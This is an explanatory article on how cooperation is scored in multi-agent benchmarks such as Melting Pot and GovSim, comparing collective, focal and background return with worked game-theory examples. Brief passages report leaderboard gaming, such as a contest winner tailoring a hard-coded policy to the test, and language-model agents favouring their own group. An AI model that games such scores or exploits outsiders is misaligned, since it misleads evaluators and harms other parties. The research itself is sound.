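# Collective return, focal return and individual payoff as measures of cooperation in multi-agent benchmarks

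## Whose reward counts when agents have partly conflicting interests?

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such games lie between common-interest games, in which all players receive the same reward, and zero-sum games such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Researchers use mixed-motive games to test how artificial agents deal with one another, and every such test needs a rule that turns the events of a game into a score. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that this is easy when a team shares one reward, because there is only one number to report. When each player has its own reward, researchers have to decide whose reward counts.

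### A shared lake

Fisheries are the classic case of partly conflicting interests. Many people fish the same stock, which grows back, and nobody can easily keep the others out. As *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts, the economist H. Scott Gordon showed in 1954 that open competition for such a resource uses up the surplus that coordinated use would have preserved, and Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968.

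*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a small version of the fishery for language-model agents. Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month for twelve months, they choose their catches privately and at the same time, and then they talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it no longer recovers. If the five together take 50 tons from a full lake, the other 50 double and refill it. Each fisher can therefore sustainably take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the year.

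Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. For the lake to refill, the group can take only 30 tons in the second month, or 6 each if split equally. After two months the greedy fisher has 26 tons and the others have 16 each. With restraint, everyone would have had 20, so the greedy fisher gains 6 tons while the group as a whole loses 10. Game theorists call this tension between what is rational for the individual and for the group a social dilemma.

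Winning is a poor measure of success in such a game. The greedy fisher finished ahead of everybody else, and did so by making the group poorer. An agent can even finish first and still do badly. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) rebuilt the fishery for simple learning agents and trained one group whose agents each learned only from their own catch. These agents asked for about 48 tons each from a full lake, which collapsed in the first month, and they ended with an average of 20 tons.

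Judging agents by whether the team won is misleading in a different way. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained agents on the average reward of the team. In the better of two versions, the lake survived all twelve months and the average catch was 113 tons, close to the sustainable 120. This is a success by total catch, but the agents had settled on an unequal split. Their equality score (one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual index of inequality) was 0.70, where 1 means identical catches. A lake where two fishers took about 198 tons each and the other three about 57 each would get the same score. Lake survival is also a poor measure of the team's success. In the other version, where the agents made more random moves during training, the lake lasted the full year because the agents barely fished, catching only 2 tons each.

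The choice of measure reflects two ideas of what a cooperative agent is. One is an agent that cares about everyone's welfare and will give something up for the group. The other serves its own side, as a good negotiator does, while finding deals that leave every party better off.

### Agents under test and the company they keep

All the fishers described above came from the same source. In practice an agent may meet unfamiliar agents, and then it matters which players the score covers. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from Melting Pot, a DeepMind test suite introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021).

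The motivating example for Melting Pot is a manufacturer of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road, among human drivers and competitors' vehicles, or the majority. Its cars have to cope with both situations. Melting Pot imitates this by mixing two groups of players. The focal population consists of the agents under test. The background population consists of fixed agents that the test's designers prepared in advance and that the focal agents never meet in training.

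A substrate is a game's map and rules, which set where things are, how players move and what earns a reward. A scenario is a substrate plus a background population. Developers may train agents on the substrate as much as they like, but scenarios are only for testing, so agents can score well only by handling unfamiliar players on a substrate they know.

In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority. In the lake example, four fishers under test would share the lake with one fixed outsider, and the test is whether the four can keep their arrangement going. In visitor mode, one fisher under test joins four outsiders who already have their own habits, and usually has to work out the local conventions and adapt. Melting Pot also has a universalization mode with no background players, where copies of a single agent fill every seat, which applies the old moral question of what would happen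 if everyone behaved like that.

### The measures

A game has $N$ players and lasts $T$ steps, and $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$. Of these players, $m$ are focal (the set $F$) and the other $N-m$ are background players (the set $B$).

| Measure | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Return | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$ | all the reward a player collects in one episode of the game |
| Individual return, or individual payoff | $R_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}$ | what one particular player got |
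| Collective return | $R_C=\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$ | what all players got together |
| Per-capita return of a group $G$ with $n$ members | $\bar R_G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in G} R_i$ | the average in that group |
| Focal return | $\bar R_F=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in F} R_i$ | how well the agents under test did, on average |
| Background return | $\bar R_B=\frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i\in B} R_i$ | how well everybody else did, on average |

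Researchers average these quantities over many episodes. If two agents take turns at a job that lowers the return of whoever does it, each gets the lower return in half of the episodes. Only each agent's long-run average return distinguishes this from one agent always doing the job. For this reason, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) first averages each agent's return, then computes the collective return, the lowest return of any agent, and the Nash welfare. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it rises as returns rise and, for a fixed total, is largest when they are equal.

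The focal, background and collective returns hang together by a simple identity:

$$R_C = m\,\bar R_F + (N-m)\,\bar R_B$$

If every player is under test, then $m=N$, the background term disappears, and focal return is collective return divided by the number of players, so the two measures rank any set of agents in the same order. With background players, the rankings can differ because focal agents can gain at the others' expense. If the greedy fisher above is the only agent under test, its greed raises focal return from 20 to 26 tons over the two months, while background return falls from 20 to 16 and collective return from 100 to 90.

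Melting Pot uses focal return as its main score. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), who describe the enlarged suite in *Melting Pot 2.0*, give a practical reason for not using collective return: the suite includes zero-sum games, where all players' rewards add up to zero however well anyone plays. They propose background return as a secondary measure, to capture side effects. An agent that does well while the players around it do worse might do the same among people, and a developer who reads only the main score will miss this warning.

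### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play evaluates agents with the partners they trained with, while cross-play pairs them with unfamiliar partners, often from a separate run of the same training method. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy game to show how much scores can differ between the two. Two players each pick one of ten levers without communicating. If they pick the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pick different levers, they score nothing. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine and score 1.0. But a pair from another training run has probably settled on a different one, and nothing in the game distinguishes the nine. Unfamiliar partners who each choose among them at random match one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that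 stands out, so it is the best choice for unfamiliar partners who reason this way.

For two-player games with a shared reward, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the scores as follows. Let $J(a,b)$ be the expected return when agent $a$ takes the first seat and agent $b$ the second, and let one training run produce the pair $(a_1,b_1)$ and another the pair $(a_2,b_2)$. Then

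$$\mathrm{SP}=J(a_1,b_1), \qquad \mathrm{XP}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(a_1,b_2)+J(a_2,b_1)\big)$$

A large gap between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score means that the agents depend on private conventions.

Self-play can also lower a model's score. *SocialGym* (2026) tests language models in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, in which a secret minority tries to outlast the majority. These models were not trained as partners, so self-play here means that the same model plays every seat. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models but only 37% against itself. This is probably because self-play in a game with opposing sides supplies a matching opponent as well as a matching partner, so a strong model meets stronger resistance. Mixed-motive games combine shared and opposed interests, and there is no general rule for whether self-play will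 raise or lower scores in them.

Choosing the partners also doesn't determine whose reward counts. In the lever game, all players share one reward, so $J$ is the same for each of them. In a cross-play test in the lake, the evaluator still has to choose whether to report the newcomer's catch, the hosts' catch or the total.

### What agents learn from and what they are judged by

The training objective is the reward that a learning method pushes an agent to maximise, and the evaluation metric is the number used to judge the finished agent. The two often differ. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others, which they call prosocial, on the per-capita return of the whole group. They then scored both kinds on focal return, so the prosocial agents learned to value every player's reward but were evaluated on a metric that excluded the background players' rewards.

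Training and testing also differ in smaller ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their learning agents on a lake with a random starting stock and no final month, using a monthly discount factor of 0.9. They then tested the agents for twelve months from a full lake, weighting every month equally. This makes little difference to the findings in the fishery, but the test results alone don't show what the agents were trained to maximize.

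With language models, an instruction can replace the training objective. *Social Priors* (2026) describes GovSim as a benchmark in which each agent is told to maximise its own long-term income from fishing, while the reported measures are how long the lake survives and how much the group catches. A group can therefore fail even though each member tried to follow its instructions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) provides a more explicit case, in which AI agents write programs that play cooperative games with partners from independent runs. The agents are told that the metric is cross-play return and that they cannot measure it while they work. They can measure self-play return, but only as a check that the program can play at all.

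A metric meant as an outside check can become an objective once people compete on its published score and start to build for it, even if no agent ever trains on it directly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Testing many variants and publishing the best already optimises for the score, since some variants will do well by luck or by suiting the particular test. Training on data from the test can have a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test set rose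 from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Cooperation benchmarks face the same pressure. A public contest based on Melting Pot ranked entrants by focal return, and the winner submitted a hard-coded policy tailored to particular substrates. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analysed the results and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not call for cooperation. They suspect that at least one leading team designed its entry for such scenarios, though the scores alone cannot establish what a team intended.

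## Can the same behaviour rank first on one metric and last on another?

Yes, and four players are enough to show it. The figures in the examples below are calculated directly from the payoffs and the players' strategies, without running experiments. Any difference in ranking therefore comes from what the metrics measure rather than from noise or poor training.

### Four players in a prisoner's dilemma

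In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues describe a Melting Pot version of the game with the same four payoffs.

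Suppose two focal players and two background players each meet the other three players once. The background players either always cooperate or always defect. The focal players can always cooperate, always defect, or follow an "in-group" policy of cooperating with each other and defecting on the background players.

Against cooperative background players, a focal player with the in-group policy gets 3 points from its focal partner and 5 from each of the two outsiders, for a total of 13. Each background player gets 3 from the other background player and nothing from the focal pair. Collective return is therefore 13 + 13 + 3 + 3 = 32. The other rows are calculated the same way.

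| Background players | Focal policy | Focal return | Background return | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always cooperate | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 11 | 3 | 28 |
| Always cooperate | In-group | 13 | 3 | 32 |
| Always defect | Always cooperate | 3 | 11 | 28 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Always defect | In-group | 5 | 3 | 16 |

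When the background players cooperate, always cooperating ranks first on collective return and last on focal return. The in-group policy has the highest focal return, but it leaves the background players with a third of what they would get playing with cooperators.

Individual payoff favours defecting on everyone, whereas focal return favours the in-group policy and collective return, which scores all four players, favours cooperating with everyone. Suppose one of the two focal players keeps to the in-group policy while the other defects on everyone. If the background players cooperate, the defector gets 15 points and its partner gets 10. Defecting therefore raises the defector's own payoff but lowers focal return, the pair's average, from 13 to 12.5.

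The rankings differ because each metric counts different effects of cooperation. A player who switches from defection to cooperation loses 2 points if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects. The switch gives a cooperating partner 3 extra points and a defecting partner 4. Individual payoff includes only the player's loss. Collective return includes both the loss and the partner's gain, which is always larger. Focal return includes the partner's gain only if the partner is focal too. The in-group policy therefore has the highest focal return in both halves of the table, and it would rank first on that metric with any background players whose behaviour doesn't depend on how the focal players treat them.

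### Credit for being exploited

Against defectors, always cooperating has by far the highest collective return, 28 points, but the two focal players get only 3 each while the defectors get 11 each. Cooperating adds 3 points to the total when the other player defects but only 1 when the other player cooperates, so unreciprocated cooperation raises collective return the most.

Measures that account for distribution don't necessarily change the ranking. The lowest return of any player is 3 under all three policies, so it doesn't separate them. Nash welfare ranks them in the same order as collective return, at about 5.7 for always cooperating, 3.9 for the in-group policy and 3 for always defecting.

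This is not obviously a mistake, because 28 is better than 16 if a defector's points are worth as much as anyone else's. But these defectors' behaviour is fixed. Real defectors might learn that defecting works, and the score doesn't reflect that.

The result also depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that an extra cooperator always raises the total if the average of the highest and lowest payoffs lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Here that average is 2.5, between 1 and 3. If a lone defector got 7 points instead of 5, the game would still be a dilemma, though some definitions exclude such payoffs. But an exploiter and its victim would together get 7 points, more than the 6 that two cooperators get. With cooperative background players, the in-group policy would then have a collective return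 of 40, compared with 36 for always cooperating, and would win on both metrics.

The same behaviour can rank first on one metric and last on another in Chicken, a game in Melting Pot. In the payoffs that Agapiou and colleagues give, two "doves" get 3 points each, two "hawks" get nothing, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 2. Compared with playing dove, playing hawk against a background dove raises the focal player's own payoff, focal return and collective return. Only background return, which falls from 3 to 2, shows the background player's loss.

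### Recognising insiders

The in-group policy works only if focal players can tell who is focal. One Melting Pot scenario puts six focal players in the prisoner's dilemma with two background players who strongly prefer to defect. Agapiou and colleagues say the focal players should cooperate with one another and defect on the background players. Since they can't know in advance who will defect, they should probably cooperate first and defect only on players who have defected on them.

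That is reciprocity rather than favouritism, but focal return can hardly distinguish the two when every outsider is a defector. When outsiders cooperate in the four-player example, an agent that cooperates with every cooperator gets 9 points and one with the in-group policy gets 13, so focal return gives the higher score to the agent that defects against outsiders unprovoked. Some entries in the public contest based on Melting Pot behaved much like the in-group agent.

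Language-model agents can favour insiders without being trained on focal return. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then received 10 points to keep or to divide between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models, the gap between what insiders and outsiders received was about 3.5 to 8 points wider with this shared history than with the group label alone. The agents also favoured newcomers who had the same label but no history with anyone.

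Chen attributes this to conformity. Favouritism fell to about zero when agents saw scripted histories of their group treating everyone equally, and it reversed when the histories showed their group favouring the other side. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism after live rounds, although Astra responded strongly to a scripted history of groups favouring their own members. The experiment establishes that many models treat insiders and outsiders differently when labels and past behaviour set them apart. It doesn't establish that they would discover the in-group policy when a score rewards it, because the agents gained nothing by favouring an insider.

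### How many players are under test

In the prisoner's dilemma, players interact in pairs, so each act of cooperation benefits one other player. A contribution to a public good benefits everyone, and the number of focal players then determines how a behaviour ranks.

Suppose each of $N$ players either keeps a unit or contributes it. A contribution costs the contributor 1 and pays $a$, the marginal per capita return, to every player, including the contributor. Private and collective interests conflict when $a$ is below 1, so that contributing is a loss for the contributor, and $Na$ is above 1, so that it is a gain for the group (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013, *Cooperation in Small Groups*). If everybody contributes, each player gains $Na-1$ per unit (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994, *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*).

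Now suppose that $m$ of the players are focal and one of them contributes a unit. The contributor, the focal players together and all players together gain or lose as follows:

$$\Delta R_i=a-1, \qquad \Delta (m\bar R_F)=ma-1, \qquad \Delta R_C=Na-1$$

Focal return therefore rises only if $ma-1$ is positive, which means that

$$m>\frac{1}{a}$$

With $m=1$, focal return is individual return and never rewards contributing. With $m=N$, it measures the same thing as collective return, per player, and always does. For eight players and $a=0.25$, the threshold is 4:

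| Focal players | Change in focal total | Change in background total | Change in collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | +1.75 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.50 | +1.50 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 8 | +1 | no background players | +1 |

The contribution and its value to the whole group are the same in every row. If every background player keeps its unit, two focal players who both contribute end up with 0.5 each instead of 1, while six who all contribute end up with 1.5 each. Collective return rises from 8 to 10 with two contributors and to 14 with six.

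People contribute even when doing so lowers their individual return. In eight-person groups with $a=0.3$, Nosenzo and colleagues found that participants contributed 23% of their tokens on average, although each token contributed lowered their own return by 0.7 of a token. Under a benchmark that scored each participant on individual return, every one of those contributions would count as an error.

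The threshold also affects comparisons between visitor and resident mode. With eight players and $a=0.25$, three visitors lose by contributing and five residents gain. This difference depends on the value of $a$. If $a$ is 0.5, three visitors also gain, and if $a$ is 0.15, even six residents lose. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) treats resident and visitor tests as controlled variations that help to assign credit for an agent's cooperative capabilities. But changing the number of focal players can also change which behaviour the metric rewards, so an agent that contributes as a resident and not as a visitor may be maximising focal return in both tests.

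The same threshold appears in older work on collective action. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) defines $k$ as the size of the smallest coalition that gains by cooperating when nobody else does. In the eight-player example, $k$ is 5. Five contributors get 1.25 each, more than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed, while the three free riders get 2.25 each. Focal return rewards contributing when at least $k$ agents are under test, even though the players outside the coalition earn more.

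### Games where contributions have other effects

The formula assumes that every contribution is worth the same. Schelling pointed out that in some dilemmas the total peaks before everybody cooperates. In one of his examples, a scheme to ration driving, most of the benefit arrives once somewhat over half the drivers take part, and the drawbacks of further participation eventually outweigh its benefits.

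In Clean Up, a seven-player Melting Pot game, players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. In one scenario, four background players do the cleaning and rarely eat. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the three focal players therefore maximise the total reward by picking apples and leaving the river alone. A metric that counted time spent cleaning as cooperation would give these focal players a low score, even though their eating raises both focal and collective return. Other Clean Up scenarios have between two and six focal players, so incentives vary within the same game.

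Another Melting Pot game, Externality Mushrooms, shows how far a ranking can turn. It has five players. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it, a green one gives 2 points split equally among all five, and a blue one gives 3 points split among the four players who did not eat it. The immediate effect on the focal players' total depends on how many of them there are:

| Mushroom | One focal player | Three focal players | All five players |
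|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Melting Pot tests this game with one focal player and with three. A lone focal player does best with red, then green, then blue, and the order is reversed when there are three focal players.

These figures leave out later effects, however. Eating a green or blue mushroom freezes the player for several steps, and which mushrooms regrow depends on which ones players eat. In the scenario where two background players prefer green mushrooms, Agapiou and colleagues note that the three focal players can eat only red ones, because the background players keep the mushrooms regrowing. The threshold gives the immediate incentive, which may differ from the incentive over a whole episode in a game with regrowth.

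### Background players that retaliate

So far the background players have not reacted to anything. Suppose instead that each pair in the prisoner's dilemma meets for $T$ rounds, and that background players follow the grim strategy, cooperating with each player until that player defects on them and then always defecting on that player. Against a grim player, always cooperating earns $3T$. Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or $T+4$ in total. Defecting earns more if there is only one round, with 5 points against 3. Both policies earn 6 over two rounds, and cooperating earns more over three or more. Over ten rounds, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14.

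In the four-player example, with ten rounds for every pair, the focal returns become:

| Focal policy | Background always cooperates | Background plays grim |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 90 | 90 |
| Always defect | 110 | 38 |
| In-group | 130 | 58 |

Against grim players, always cooperating moves from last place to first. It also has the highest collective return, at 360 points, compared with 212 for the in-group policy and 172 for always defecting, so the metrics no longer conflict.

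An agent that knows when the game will stop can do slightly better than cooperating to the end by defecting only in the last round, which earns $3T+2$ because the grim player has no time left to retaliate. If the game instead continues with probability $\delta$ after each round, the agent never knows which round is the last, and with these payoffs cooperation is at least as good as defection when $\delta$ is one half or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the mathematician John Nash described grim in comments on one of the earliest prisoner's dilemma experiments, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, meaning that neither of two grim players could do better by switching to another strategy.

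In a game with a fixed number of rounds, two perfectly rational players would both defect in the last round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Scripted background players and many people don't reason this way. In Isaac and colleagues' ten-round public goods experiments, fewer than 40% of the players in groups of 100 contributed nothing in the last round.

Some Melting Pot scenarios use grim players, and others use players that tolerate one defection and retaliate after a second. An agent could exploit a tolerant player once, but it doesn't know which kind it faces. In a ten-round game, defecting in the first round and cooperating afterwards scores 32 points against a tolerant player, 2 more than cooperating throughout. Against a grim player, the agent gets 5 points in the first round, nothing in the second, when it cooperates and the grim player defects, and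 1 point in each of the last eight, when both defect. Its total is 13, which is 17 less than cooperating throughout. Defecting first therefore raises the agent's expected score only if at least about nine in ten partners are tolerant.

The choice of background players is therefore part of the metric. Suppose an agent must either always cooperate or always defect over ten rounds, and its partners are a mixture of grim players and unconditional cooperators. Cooperating earns 30 points with either type of partner. Defecting earns 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a grim player, so cooperation has the higher focal return only if more than five-ninths of the partners are grim. A designer can reverse the ranking by changing the proportion of grim players, without changing the payoffs or the scoring formula.

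## What does collective return show, and what does it hide?

Papers on learning agents in social dilemmas now usually report collective return as their main measure, but the first experiments counted actions, such as how often one agent fired at another.

### From counting acts to adding rewards

The work that established the measure dates from 2017 and 2018. Its agents were small neural networks that learned grid-world games by trial and error. Later benchmarks still use its games and formulas.

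Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game with the payoffs of a social dilemma in which cooperating is a way of playing over many steps rather than a single move. In Gathering, one of their two games, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. The researchers measured cooperation by how rarely the gatherers fired and how many wolves were present at each capture, and used the players' rewards to check that the games were social dilemmas.

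Such counts are easy to interpret, but nobody can compare beam shots with wolves, and somebody has to decide for each game which acts are cooperative. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, turned to outcomes instead. Their agents harvest apples that grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and that never grow back in an area that someone has stripped bare. The agents can also fire a beam that sends whoever it hits into time-out for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could describe how such a group is doing, and proposed four:

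| Measure | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $U=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\right]$ | how much the group earns per step |
| Equality | $E=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert}{2N\sum_{i}R_i}$ | how evenly the players share it |
| Sustainability | $S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_i\right]$, where $t_i=\mathbb{E}[t\mid r_{i,t}>0]$ | how late in the episode rewards arrive |
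| Peace | $P=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[NT-\sum_{i}\sum_{t}I_{i,t}\right]$ | how many players are in play on average |

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $t_i$ is the average step at which player $i$ collects a reward, and $I_{i,t}$ is 1 if player $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

The paper's formula for efficiency divides collective return by the number of steps, but its text describes an average over players. The difference doesn't affect rankings if the numbers of players and steps are fixed, but it is a reason to check what researchers divided by before comparing values from different papers.

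Equality is the same score as in the lake example, one minus the Gini coefficient. If no player has a negative return, equality is at least $1/N$, which it reaches when one player gets everything. The score stops making sense in games where players can lose points. For example, two players with returns of 60 and −50 have an equality of −4.5.

Sustainability measures only when agents eat apples. A group that eats steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and a group that eats all the apples at a steady pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100. But a group whose members each eat a single apple at step 900 scores 900.

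These measures diverged during training. At first the agents moved at random, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. After about 900 episodes the agents had become good enough at harvesting to deplete the apples. At the low point they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. Efficiency began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level. Peace kept falling, however, because the agents had learned to shoot one another out of the game, which left fewer harvesters in play at any moment and allowed the apples to last.

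Judged by collective return alone, the harmless beginners and the trigger-happy veterans did about equally well.

### Why the total became the default

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave efficiency its present name, collective return, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and repeated the warning that no single number is enough. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) already called collective return the traditional metric in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*.

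Collective return is simple and means the same thing in every game, although it is useless in zero-sum games. Unlike many alternatives, it always rises when a change makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Equality can fall in that case, and the lowest return can stay the same.

Collective return also includes waste that a count of cooperative acts would miss. Hughes and colleagues studied Harvest, a version of the apple game in which five players can fine one another. A fine takes 1 point from the player who imposes it and 50 from the target. The researchers gave some agents an aversion to earning less than others. One such agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined the agents that ate too much. Apple consumption and sustainability both improved, but neither measure includes the points lost to fines. Collective return does, because it falls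 by 51 points with each fine. Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as grossly inefficient.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) argued that collective return, the group's total reward, gives "a clear signal" of how well the agents have learned to cooperate, because the payoff per agent in these games is higher if all agents cooperate.

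Cooperation raises collective return, but a high collective return doesn't prove that agents cooperated, because it can have other causes. The same researchers found one.

### A high score from an agent that never learned

Jaques and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for influencing what other agents did, and compared them with ordinary learners in two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Each group had five agents, and the researchers trained each kind of group from five random seeds. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples and so got nothing. Those runs had very high collective returns because four harvesters put less pressure on the apples than five, not because the group had learned restraint.

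To deal with this, the researchers followed earlier work and dropped from their main results every Harvest seed in which an agent had failed to learn to gather. They also plotted the results again with collective return multiplied by equality, $R_C(1-G)$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient. The agents with the influence reward still scored higher, so the problem doesn't undermine the main finding.

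Neither remedy is complete. Dropping seeds removes runs where an agent gathers nothing but keeps runs where it gathers almost nothing. The weighting penalizes exclusion only mildly. If four of five agents earn the same and the fifth earns zero, the Gini coefficient is 0.2 and the score falls by a fifth, so this group still beats a perfectly equal one if its total is more than 25% higher.

Exclusion was not just a result of failed learning, because it also occurred when Jaques and colleagues trained agents directly on the group's reward. Each agent learned from its own reward plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. As expected, these agents reached higher collective returns than ordinary learners in both games. But across all the training settings searched for Cleanup, every group with a collective return above 20 included at least one agent whose own return was not positive. By comparison,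 the best influence-trained groups in Cleanup reached a collective return of 392.

### Altruists who leave most of the group poor

McKee and colleagues found the same pattern in a study of what happens when agents give different weights to others' rewards. They gave each agent a target angle for dividing reward between itself and the rest. A target of 0° means all the reward goes to the agent, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means everything goes to the others. Each agent was trained to maximize its own reward minus a penalty for missing its target. Each population had 30 agents, five of which played together in each episode. In uniform populations all agents had the same angle, and in mixed populations the angles varied around a mean.

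The table gives the average results for the three kinds of uniform population and for the mixed populations with the highest mean angle:

| Population | Collective return, HarvestPatch | Equality, HarvestPatch | Collective return, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° (altruist) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
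| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, another apple-harvesting game, the altruists have by far the highest collective return and by far the lowest equality. McKee and colleagues explain this as the altruists' way of resolving a dilemma, since each wants the others to have the apples but some agent has to eat them. Most of the altruists specialised in supporting the group, and a small number took the reward, against their own preferences.

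Equality alone would be no better as a guide. In HarvestPatch, the uniform 45° population ranks first on equality, but its collective return is less than half that of the altruists.

The researchers then compared median returns, because a few very rich agents can raise an average but not a median. In HarvestPatch the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones, and in Cleanup it was 14.4 against 4.2. These figures pool all 80 mixed populations and all 12 uniform ones for each game, including the selfish ones, so they don't compare mixed populations with altruists specifically. Pooled the same way, the average collective return in HarvestPatch was about 935 for uniform populations and 801 for mixed ones. In HarvestPatch, then, collective return is higher in uniform populations but the median is higher in mixed ones, while in Cleanup both are higher in mixed populations.

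### Reporting the total alongside the poorest player

Some current work reports several measures. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026), for example, reports total return, the lowest return and Nash welfare. It tests whether agents can learn to cooperate when they can see one another but not one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses that prediction to judge how well the others are doing.

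In Clean Up with five agents, the highest total came from agents that could see the true rewards of the others and gained when the others' average rose. They collected 1,530 apples. The richest agent ate a third of them and cleaned almost nothing, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing throughout. Nash welfare was only 70, although the agents averaged about 300 apples. (With a plain geometric mean it would have been zero. The researchers add 1 to each return before taking the mean and subtract it afterwards, so that one penniless agent doesn't wipe out the whole score.)

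Agents in another group had to estimate each other's rewards and were averse to inequality. The group collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the eating and a fifth of the cleaning. Its Nash welfare was 270, equal to its average return. The answer to the paper's central question also depends on the measure. Across all the training settings that the researchers tried in Clean Up, the agents with the highest collective return saw the true rewards, while those with the highest Nash welfare did not.

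In Escape Room, another of the paper's games, three agents in a group of five have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave through a door for 10 points each. The best possible total is 17, and a group can reach it whether the same three agents always pull the lever or all five take turns and average 3.4 each. All the groups that learned to escape settled on fixed roles. When the researchers gave the agents a running record of what each had earned, the agents shared the losses more widely, but their total dropped to about a quarter of the optimum.

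Nash welfare also doesn't show whether agents are concerned for one another. In Commons Harvest, the highest value went to a control group whose agents took no account of one another, so a good score there is evidence only of a good distribution.

### Adding rewards that have no common unit

Even a complete set of returns can be meaningfully added up only if a point means the same for every player. In most grid worlds it does, because the designers made an apple worth 1 to everybody. Outside such games, the scale of a reward is often arbitrary. If an agent pursues only its own reward, doubling all its rewards doesn't change its best behaviour, but it can change which group has the higher total.

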